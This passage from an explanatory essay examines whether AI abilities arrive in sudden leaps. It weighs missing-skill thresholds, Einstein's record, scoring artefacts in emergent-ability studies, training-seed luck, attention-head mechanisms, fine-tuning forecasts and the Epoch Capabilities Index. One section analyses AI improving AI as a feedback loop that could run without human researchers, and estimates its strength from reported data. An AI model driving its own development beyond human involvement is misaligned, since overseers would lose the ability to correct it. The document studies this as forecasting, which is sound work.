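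Ngo points out that a late insight could matter more because computers keep getting more powerful. A list of good opening moves helps a strong Go program less than a weak one, because the strong program can work out the moves itself. But a better way of learning from practice may help much more on a large computer than on a small one. Ngo suspects, though he is very uncertain, that AI has moved towards insights that improve learning. If so, AI Impacts' historical cases may be a poor guide, and he would rather look at fields where an essential resource also became exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing. Developers could check more directly by trying a new method on models of several sizes to see whether its advantage grows.

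### The last missing component

Many tasks need several skills, and a system fails if any one is too weak. Skills improve at different speeds. When the slowest becomes good enough, a system that was failing can suddenly do the whole task, and by then its other skills may be far better than necessary. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere.

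Suppose the archive with the parish registers also answers questions about family history. A clerk needs eight hours for each one, spent finding documents, reading old handwriting, translating Latin and remembering who is who across dozens of pages. The archive rates AI on each skill and requires at least 70 on all four. The AI scores 80 for finding, 85 for reading and 90 for translating, but only 40 for remembering. Its memory improves by ten points a year and the other skills stay where they are. The weakest skill limits the result:

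result = min(80, 85, 90, memory)

| Year | Result | Clerk's hours per question if the AI must work alone | Clerk's hours if the clerk does the remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The result rises by ten points a year. Only the number of questions the AI can answer alone jumps, from none to all in year 3. In year 4, memory reaches 80 and ties with finding documents as the weakest skill, so improving memory further makes no difference.

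The last column contains the strongest reply. People can supply the missing skill, so the archive saves five and a half hours per question from the start, and crossing the threshold saves only one more hour. Ngo observes that an animal can't get this help and has to be good at everything it needs to survive. This is another reason to expect AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly than our ancestors' did.

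People can't always supply the ability an AI lacks, though. AI Impacts notes that if a computer is fast but can't drive safely, its speed can't be combined with a human's steering. Similarly, a clerk in the archive who spends an hour on each question answers eight a day, while an AI working alone might answer thousands. If people are waiting with thousands of questions, removing the clerk's last hour per question matters more than all the earlier time savings.

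Another reply, based on economics, is that valuable thresholds produce jumps in technical scores rather than in usefulness per dollar. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful when their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers whose guns reach 100 would then pay almost a hundred times as much to get past 500. Buyers would get a much better gun for a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money wouldn't. AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this argument. I expect it to hold less well for software, which is cheap to copy once somebody has paid to develop it.

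Whether many fields would leap together depends on what AI lacks in each one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory may be holding AI back generally, in which case fixing it could let AI leap in many fields at once. But if an archive needs better memory, a law firm needs reliable citations and a hospital needs dexterity, they will cross their thresholds at different times. A forecaster can investigate this by having a person supply one skill at a time. If the same skill is enough to make AI succeed in field after field, a joint leap is plausible.

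### AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky's feedback argument from 2008 is that, past some point, AI progress should sustain itself, because designing AI is intellectual work, AI can increasingly do such work, and it does the work better as it improves.

The chain reaction gives a way to calculate this. If each event causes k further events on average, the expected total from one event is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

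for any k below 1. This is the formula for copied skills again. One event leads to 10 in total when k = 0.9 and to 100 when k = 0.99. From k = 1 upwards the expected total has no limit.

For AI, an event is an improvement of some standard size. At k = 0.5, each improvement by human researchers leads, directly or indirectly, to one more on average, so progress runs twice as fast as it would without feedback. At k = 0.9, it runs ten times as fast. Feedback can therefore speed up AI research greatly while the research still depends on people. Progress could continue without them only if k were above 1.

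AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate. Even *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which takes the danger seriously, gives the ordinary example of better computer chips running better tools for designing chips. Loops weaken because k doesn't stay constant. Uranium atoms are all alike, but *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* concedes that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. Each round therefore needs a new invention, and inventions tend to get harder to find.

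Missing components can weaken the loop as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research for the same computing power from AI that can do a larger share of research tasks. Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks AI can't do delay the rest.

The length of each round matters too. Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes because a round took only about a tenth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took three months, a doubling would take almost 290 years at the same k, or five months at k = 1.5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero, though growth that never does this could still be dangerously fast. Rewriting the software around a model can take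 seconds, but better pretraining takes months and new chip-making technology can take decades.

The best evidence about the current loop comes from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Some specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

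These figures give a crude estimate for k of a little under 0.4, since AI's added contribution is about 0.7 (80% of 0.9) out of a total rate of 1.9. The estimate leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025 and assumes that the next improvement will feed back as strongly as the average one. Shortly before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds very roughly to a k between 0.1 and 0.2.

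Both estimates are well below 1, but METR found that AI's contribution was growing and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Warning signs would also be hard to read near the threshold. A value of 0.95 would be difficult to tell from 1.05 because, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses, measurements of AI ability are rough.

AI Impacts said it could find this argument strong if there were good reason to expect an unusually fast, persistent feedback loop and quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Such models now exist. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. With METR's findings as well, the feedback argument is considerably stronger than it was in 2018. The remaining disagreement is about whether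 the loop will persist, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for settling it by experiment. The most informative result would be a speed-up that kept growing while computing power and staff stayed constant.

Feedback could also affect how closely fields advance together. Even if every field needs separate work, automated researchers might do it, building training tasks and graders for fields that no human team had thought worth the effort. They would struggle more where good work is hard to recognise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that current methods would succeed in fields without a clean way to score results, even with unlimited computing power.

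### Differences among people

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* bases its argument on Albert Einstein. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained why tiny particles jitter in a fluid, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². His brain was built much like those of other physicists, and he hadn't received three times as much training. The post concludes that near Einstein's level, small increases in intelligence greatly increase what a mind can accomplish, even if AI doesn't improve itself.

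But scientific achievement depends on being first. Suppose physics has ten problems at each level of difficulty, and the best physicists have solved everything up to level 100. A newcomer who can manage level 102 solves twenty problems that no one else could. The newcomer looks incomparably better than colleagues who solve none of those twenty, but can solve 1,020 problems in total to their 1,000, a difference of 2%. The number of problems a physicist can solve rises with ability at the same rate above level 100 as below it. A reader of the post made the same objection, arguing that we can learn almost nothing about intelligence in absolute terms from Einstein's lead over other physicists.

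Another reader thought that evolution had never tuned human brains for abstract physics, so small variations could still make a large difference. Developers do tune AI for abstract reasoning, and may already have used up the easy gains. This argument applies Christiano's reply about chimpanzees to differences among humans. Others credited Einstein's creativity or his willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas. It also isn't clear that his gift was general. He lacked John von Neumann's mathematical skill, though von Neumann reportedly envied his physical intuition.

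Einstein's record is therefore poor evidence that ability rises steeply at the top of the human range, but better evidence that a small lead in ability can have large consequences. An AI slightly ahead of every human could produce a burst of discoveries, because nobody would have made them yet. Researchers could test whether ability itself rises steeply by giving models of slightly different strength the same large set of problems, including ones that people solved long ago, and checking whether the number solved climbs suddenly.

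### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Jump in a measured score | Jump in usefulness | Spread across fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | Not necessarily, since brains changed gradually | Yes | Yes, very widely |
| One simple algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the idea is general |
| Last missing component | Only on tests of whole tasks done alone | Yes, where people can't fill the gap | Only if fields lack the same component |
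| AI that improves AI | A steeper slope rather than a jump | Only as fast as the slope allows | Likely, but weaker where work is hard to score |
| Differences among people | No | Yes, at the frontier of research | Little support |

The simple-algorithm argument is the only one that predicts all three outcomes, but recent breakthroughs give it little support. The feedback argument has the best current evidence, but feedback should appear as a bend in the trend over many models. The missing-component argument is the most practical place to start for a forecaster judging one field, because they can test the field's skills separately.

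The claim that skills spread from one kind of task to another has the least evidence. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects gradual change, discussed what would settle their disagreement. They agreed that one thing to watch is whether training on games, code and simulations improves performance on messier work, such as booking flights. Cotra pointed out that such tests are hard to construct because outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on.

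## Checking whether a jump comes from the test or from the model

When a benchmark score leaps, the model may have learned something suddenly, or it may have improved steadily while the scoring hid its early progress. The argument over which is more common goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which gathered dozens of apparent leaps. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

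One prominent jump was in arithmetic. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as their training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, until the version with 13 billion parameters did far better. Google's LaMDA made the same leap only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but those with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed it, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, later succeeded.

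If abilities really appear like this, the next model could succeed in a field where every current model fails, and forecasters could not predict it from past scores.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score had created most of the leaps. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scores. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, and multiple-choice grade gives one only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

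Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same answers differently. GPT-3's ability to add four-digit numbers leapt when only exact matches counted as correct, but improved smoothly when they counted how many pieces of each answer were wrong. LaMDA's leaps on several multiple-choice tasks also disappeared under a smoother score. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing suitable scores, though nobody had reported such jumps in those networks before.

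The 92% figure is the share of leaps that appear under two scores, not the share that vanish under another score. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore answers from only two families of language models, so they couldn't check whether all of those leaps would vanish. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, most leaps would appear under them anyway. But many of the tasks have several scores, which makes the concentration stronger evidence that the choice of score matters.

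Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and showed on six tasks that small models were improving even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

### How scoring turns steady progress into a leap

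Suppose an answer needs five correct steps and the model gets each one right with independent probability p. The chance that all five are right is

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

With more steps, the same multiplication has a stronger effect:

| Chance of getting one step right | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

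Raising p from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.3 points to the five-step score, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds about four. A chart of full successes therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, even if p rises at a constant rate. Unlike the weakest-skill argument, this explanation doesn't require a single skill to be holding the others back.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect the formula to model size through loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting n tokens right is e^(−n × loss), and when n is large, the rise in that chance can look like a leap on a chart.

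The steps aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned to carry digits may get a whole sum right, while one that hasn't gets most of it wrong. In the extreme case, all five steps succeed or fail together, and the chance of full success at p = 50% is 50% instead of 3%. The share of partly right answers can show whether the steps are linked in this way. If they were independent, about 94% of answers would be partly right at p = 50%. If nearly every answer is completely right or completely wrong, multiplying the steps' probabilities can't explain the leap.

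Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model makes only one choice. Suppose successive models give the correct one of two options a probability of 40%, 45%, 49% and 51%. Their accuracy scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls smoothly from 0.36 to 0.24. A whole benchmark jumps for this reason only if models pass 50% on many of its questions at about the same time.

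### Why a leap in the score can still matter

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that for many practical purposes, only complete success counts. Suppose the archive with the parish registers accepted only faultless pages, each 200 words long. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of words right would produce a faultless page about 2% of the time. At 99.5% word accuracy, about 37% of pages would be faultless, and at 99.9%, about 82%. The archive would go from almost no usable pages to mostly usable ones while word accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

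A smoother score can also give too much credit to a wrong answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. The survey notes that this counts as one small edit, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. An answer of 9725, which is wrong by only 1, would get the same score.

A forecaster needs the smooth measure to track how fast the model is improving and the strict one to tell when the improvement becomes useful. Because the formula connects the two, a leap of this kind is fairly predictable.

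Steady progress could even produce leaps in usefulness in many fields at once, without any threshold inside the model. If a general improvement makes models more reliable at each step of most kinds of work, tasks with similar numbers of steps might become practical at about the same time.

### Leaps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain after researchers change the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct option, and by Brier score. All three improved noticeably only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also still found the pattern when they used a probability-based score on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test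 of everyday knowledge.

These are single-answer questions, so multiplied probabilities can't be the cause. But the leap is more of a bend than a step. Snell and colleagues describe it with the formula

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises afterwards. At L = E the score is still at chance, and it climbs from there. A developer whose next release skips from well before the bend to well past it would appear to have made a sudden breakthrough.

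*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the choice of score explains some jumps but not all. The rest need an explanation based on what happens inside the model, and two sets of experiments have made progress towards one.

### The same model with different luck

Training begins with random numbers, and developers usually feed in the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of model 200 times, changing only the seed.

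The smallest models never solved the longer sums. Above a certain size, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the successful group grew as the models got bigger. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, while the average over all runs rose much more gradually. The two groups stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a smooth measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

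Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a leap or a steady climb, depending on luck. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A single series of runs might first succeed at the second size or at the fourth, and either would seem to be the exact size the skill requires.

These experiments still had a threshold between two and three layers, where success went from impossible to possible. But most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger still, so an ordinary scaling chart would have put the threshold too high.

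Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train many large language models from scratch, so they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the weights in the top layers with random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They made 80 versions for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions.

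Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the versions that scored zero were failing to answer in the required format. What appeared suddenly was largely the ability to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. The experiment is also about relearning, since most of each model was already trained at the start. Still, it shows that more examples of the task can have the same effect as a bigger model.

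Making a model larger doesn't always remove the randomness. In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from training data that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

The date of a leap may therefore be partly due to chance, though competition between developers reduces this somewhat. If four developers each have an independent 30% chance of getting an ability from their next model, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. The best score across all developers should then be steadier than any one company's record.

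### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced some sudden gains to attention, a part of the model made up of many small components called heads. Each head weights the current and earlier tokens and brings in information from them according to those weights. A head's attention pattern is where it puts the weight, for example almost entirely on the previous token.

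Their main experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and ten seeds at each size. The four tasks were simple:

- copying the end of a string that had appeared earlier
- completing a word that had appeared earlier
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people a sentence refers to

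Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, but all ten models at each of the two sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because this probability is a smooth measure, the scoring can't have created the jump.

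At the same moment, several heads developed recognisable attention patterns. In the copying task, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another learned to find the text to copy. To test whether these patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the checkpoint just after. They changed nothing else, and the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance, which means it could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens.

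Artificial tasks helped show why this learning is abrupt. In one, models had to predict the next state of a row of coloured cells, where each cell depended only on its neighbours in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right cells, learning began after about 100 steps. The rule was the same for short and long rows, but the relevant cells were harder to find in a long one. Adding heads helped, perhaps because it made it more likely that one of them would find those cells.

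### How far the small-model results carry

The largest Pythia model in the study was roughly 4,400 times smaller than GPT-4's unofficially estimated size, and the study's tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more complex abilities. Neither their experiments nor those of Zhao and colleagues include reinforcement learning, which gives current models much of their skill at programming and mathematics.

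Even within one simple task, the leap came at different times for different examples, so Baherwani and colleagues based their main analysis on one example at a time. The same learning would look smoother if averaged over hundreds of examples, and could look perfectly smooth if averaged over thousands of unrelated skills. An index such as Epoch AI's can therefore follow a straight line even when learning inside a model is abrupt.

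A whole benchmark can leap only if many of its questions depend on the same newly learned skill. This is plausible when the questions all require a particular answer format or copying from earlier text, but less so for a law exam that tests hundreds of separate facts. A leap across fields would require a component that all of them use, which the Pythia study didn't look for. Within the copying task, it found that two examples shared, on average, about six of their 16 most important heads, which is more than chance would predict but still fewer than half.

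Random success probably matters most for abilities near the limit of what a model can learn, since the larger models in these studies usually succeeded more reliably. Those are also the abilities that forecasters of leading models care about, but developers are unlikely to train a leading model 80 times to measure how much its success depends on chance.

### Checks to run on a leap

The easiest check is to change the measure. A forecaster with access to the model's answers can give partial credit, count correct steps or use the probability of the correct option. One who has only the published scores can invert the multiplication formula to estimate the success rate per step, p = score^(1/n), where n is the number of steps. On a task with five independent steps, scores of 1%, 10% and 33% correspond to 40%, 63% and 80% per step, which looks much more like steady progress.

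The prompt is worth checking at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists it among the things to check when a model appears to leap, along with the measure, the mix of questions and the mechanism (Zhao, 2026). Prompting is part of elicitation, which also includes the tools, computing budget and repeated attempts used to bring out what a model can do. A multiple-choice score well below the guessing rate may mean the model is failing at the format, as many of the Qwen models were.

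Next, the forecaster should separate easy questions from hard ones, because a mixture can create a threshold that neither group has by itself. In this invented example, five successive models take a test with four options per question, half of them easy and half hard:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 25% |
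| 4 | 55% | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 65% | 25% | 45% |

Each hard question has a tempting wrong answer. Models 2 and 3 are capable enough to choose it, and model 4 starts to avoid it. Scores on the easy questions improve at a constant rate from the start, but the test as a whole seems to show no ability until model 4. The forecaster should sort the questions into easy and hard by something other than the new model's results, such as how often people get them right. Sorting by the new model's results would put questions it got right by chance in the easy group and exaggerate its gain there.

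If the leap is still there, the next step is to repeat the training with different seeds. If the leap then appears at a different model size, it was partly luck. Outsiders can't do this with a leading model, but they can check whether other developers' models of similar general capability show the same leap. This is a weaker test, because those models differ in data and design. If only one model shows the leap, its developer may have been lucky or may have trained specifically for the task, and neither is a reason to expect leaps in other fields.

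Looking for an internal mechanism comes last because it takes the most work and requires access to the model's weights. The best evidence is an intervention like the one on Pythia, where changing a few attention patterns also changed the ability. Finding an internal feature that appeared at the same time as the jump is much weaker evidence, since much else changes between two checkpoints. A forecaster who identifies the mechanism can check which other tasks use it. That is more informative about whether several tasks will jump together than any score on the original test.

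### Repeated attempts

These checks come after a jump. The simplest way to find an ability before it shows is to let a model try many times, because a test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate of one in a thousand. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more arithmetic questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance, and that accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

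If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a success rate of one in a thousand, that is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. If all n attempts fail, the true rate is probably below 3/n, but the model may still have the ability.

With enough attempts, a forecaster can find a trend that an ordinary test would miss. Suppose three successive models succeed 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the time. A 100-question test would most likely show no successes for the first two and perhaps one for the third. Many more attempts would show that the success rate is growing tenfold with each model, so the forecaster could expect something like 10% from the next one. The growth must slow after that, since the rate can't exceed 100%.

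However, rare successes may be lucky guesses. Snell and colleagues note that always giving the most common answer in the training set gets 2.6% right on GSM8K, a test of primary-school word problems. An average can also hide uneven results. One success in a thousand might mean that a model occasionally solves every problem, or that it always solves one problem and never the other 999. Testing each problem repeatedly shows which is true. A correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is useful only if somebody can recognise it.

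The method can also give false reassurance. It works best when the model improves steadily and only its score jumps. In the Pythia runs, the correct token's probability stayed very low until shortly before the jump, so repeated attempts might have given little warning.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may reveal an ability that is still too weak to show in ordinary use. Snell and colleagues took versions of OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models, saved at different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on four benchmarks. Some versions that were too weak to beat chance with only a few examples in the prompt did so after fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker versions beat chance.

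That regularity makes a forecast possible. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model with different amounts of data and recorded where the bend came each time. They described its position with the formula

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are numbers chosen to fit the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicted the pretraining loss at which larger models would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

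Snell and colleagues checked their predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks the prediction was within 0.1 units of loss, a difference of about 10% in the typical probability given to the correct token. To find out how early the method worked, they then removed the stronger checkpoints from the data. On MMLU, they could predict the bend from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, that would give about a year's warning for MMLU and less than six months for CommonsenseQA.

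A few hundred examples were sometimes enough to bring out an ability in a model that otherwise scored at chance. Together with the Qwen results, this suggests that work on a specific field can partly replace general improvement. A forecaster who expects a field to leap when models reach a certain level of general capability should therefore check whether anyone is collecting training examples for it, because the leap could come earlier.

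But fine-tuning may teach a skill instead of revealing one. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or brings out an ability that is already there. If it adds something that ordinary training never would, the predicted leap might not happen. Forecasters might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an ability is far off when it isn't. This is more likely for work that combines many skills, such as a long project with several tools, because light fine-tuning may fail to bring those skills together.

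The published accuracy may also overstate how well the method works, because Snell and colleagues already had the larger models and compared several versions of the method on the same four benchmarks. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though predictions from both weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded. They attributed the failure to noise.

Snell and colleagues also made one forecast without knowing the answer. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. From fine-tuning results, they predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A proper test of that prediction would require training a larger model on the same data.

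## Estimating how far a field moves with general capability

Fine-tuning forecasts cover one benchmark at a time. To forecast a whole field, a forecaster also needs to know how much the field's scores usually rise when general capability rises. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to calculate this because it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale.

### From a capability score to a benchmark score

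Each model on the index has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score about 27%, a model at 170 about 73%, and a model at 180 about 88%. A ten-point gain in capability raises the score less near the top, where the curve flattens.

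The slope determines how quickly scores climb as general capability rises. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% on WeirdML takes about 35 points of capability, or two and a half years at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. On ARC-AGI it takes only 13 points, or eleven months. Slopes differ partly because some benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, while others have questions of similar difficulty that models start to answer correctly at about the same time. A field with a steep slope can therefore seem to leap even when general capability rises at a constant rate.

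Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started from a table of scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the known scores. Only about a fifth of the table was filled in, but enough models had been scored on the same benchmarks to make the rest comparable. The method doesn't use release dates or computing budgets, so it doesn't assume the steady rise seen in the index over time.

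The scale for capability and difficulty is arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty score leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every score and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A forecaster can use a benchmark's difficulty and slope to turn expected general progress into an expected field score. If today's best model is at 160 and scores 50% on the invented benchmark, a model 14 points higher next year should score about 80%. A score of 60% would mean the field had fallen behind general capability, and 95% would mean it had moved well ahead.

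Such a prediction is more reliable when more models have been scored on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Both figures probably overstate its predictive accuracy a little, because the formula had already been fitted to those scores. The difficulty of a new benchmark is harder to estimate, because most models score near zero, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. This makes leaps harder to forecast, because models usually still score near zero in a field that hasn't leapt yet.

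Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and kept the rest for checking. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Combining benchmarks evidently helps, although METR's tasks are mostly software work, which the index covers well.

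### Why one number predicts so much

A single index works because a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on most others. Rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only a little lower, 0.68, between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

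Some benchmarks follow the index much more closely than others. Their correlations with it ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in rank that the index accounts for, which is about 81% for the median benchmark but only 21% for the lowest. These correlations are somewhat too high because each benchmark also feeds into the index. A forecaster should find out where a field falls in that range before assuming it will rise with general capability.

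Principal component analysis uses all the benchmarks together. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with coding scores on one axis and mathematics scores on the other. If models that score well on one also score well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first. The same calculation works with dozens of benchmarks. If the first component accounted for all the variance (the spread between models), one number per model would be enough to reproduce every score.

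In Epoch AI's data, the first component holds about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and mostly similar in size, so it is roughly an average. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute got a much higher figure, 90%, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analysed 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. In human intelligence testing, 40% to 60% is typical.

Correlations and component shares sound like two kinds of evidence, but they are mostly the same evidence. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

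(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, and Zhu measured 79.4%.

### The second dimension

After the general component is removed, the largest remaining pattern in Epoch AI's data separates Claude models from others. Greg Burnham, who wrote the Epoch AI post, named it "Claudiness". It gives positive weight to benchmarks in which a model works as an agent, operating a computer or doing office tasks over many steps, and negative weight to video understanding, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the pattern could equally be named after OpenAI with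 the signs reversed.

This component is barely larger than random data would produce, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on, which makes it more believable than the statistics alone would make it.

Burnham offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, models have one shared ability, while in the "contingent" world they have separate abilities that developers improve together. Suppose a new training method sharply improves general models at software. In a deep world, the method raises the shared ability, so law, chemistry and fields that nobody trained for should improve at about the same time. Any threshold in the shared ability would affect many fields together. In a contingent world, law improves when somebody pays for legal training data, and a leap in software is little help in predicting when that will happen. Progress would still look broad,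 but only while developers had the money to work on everything.

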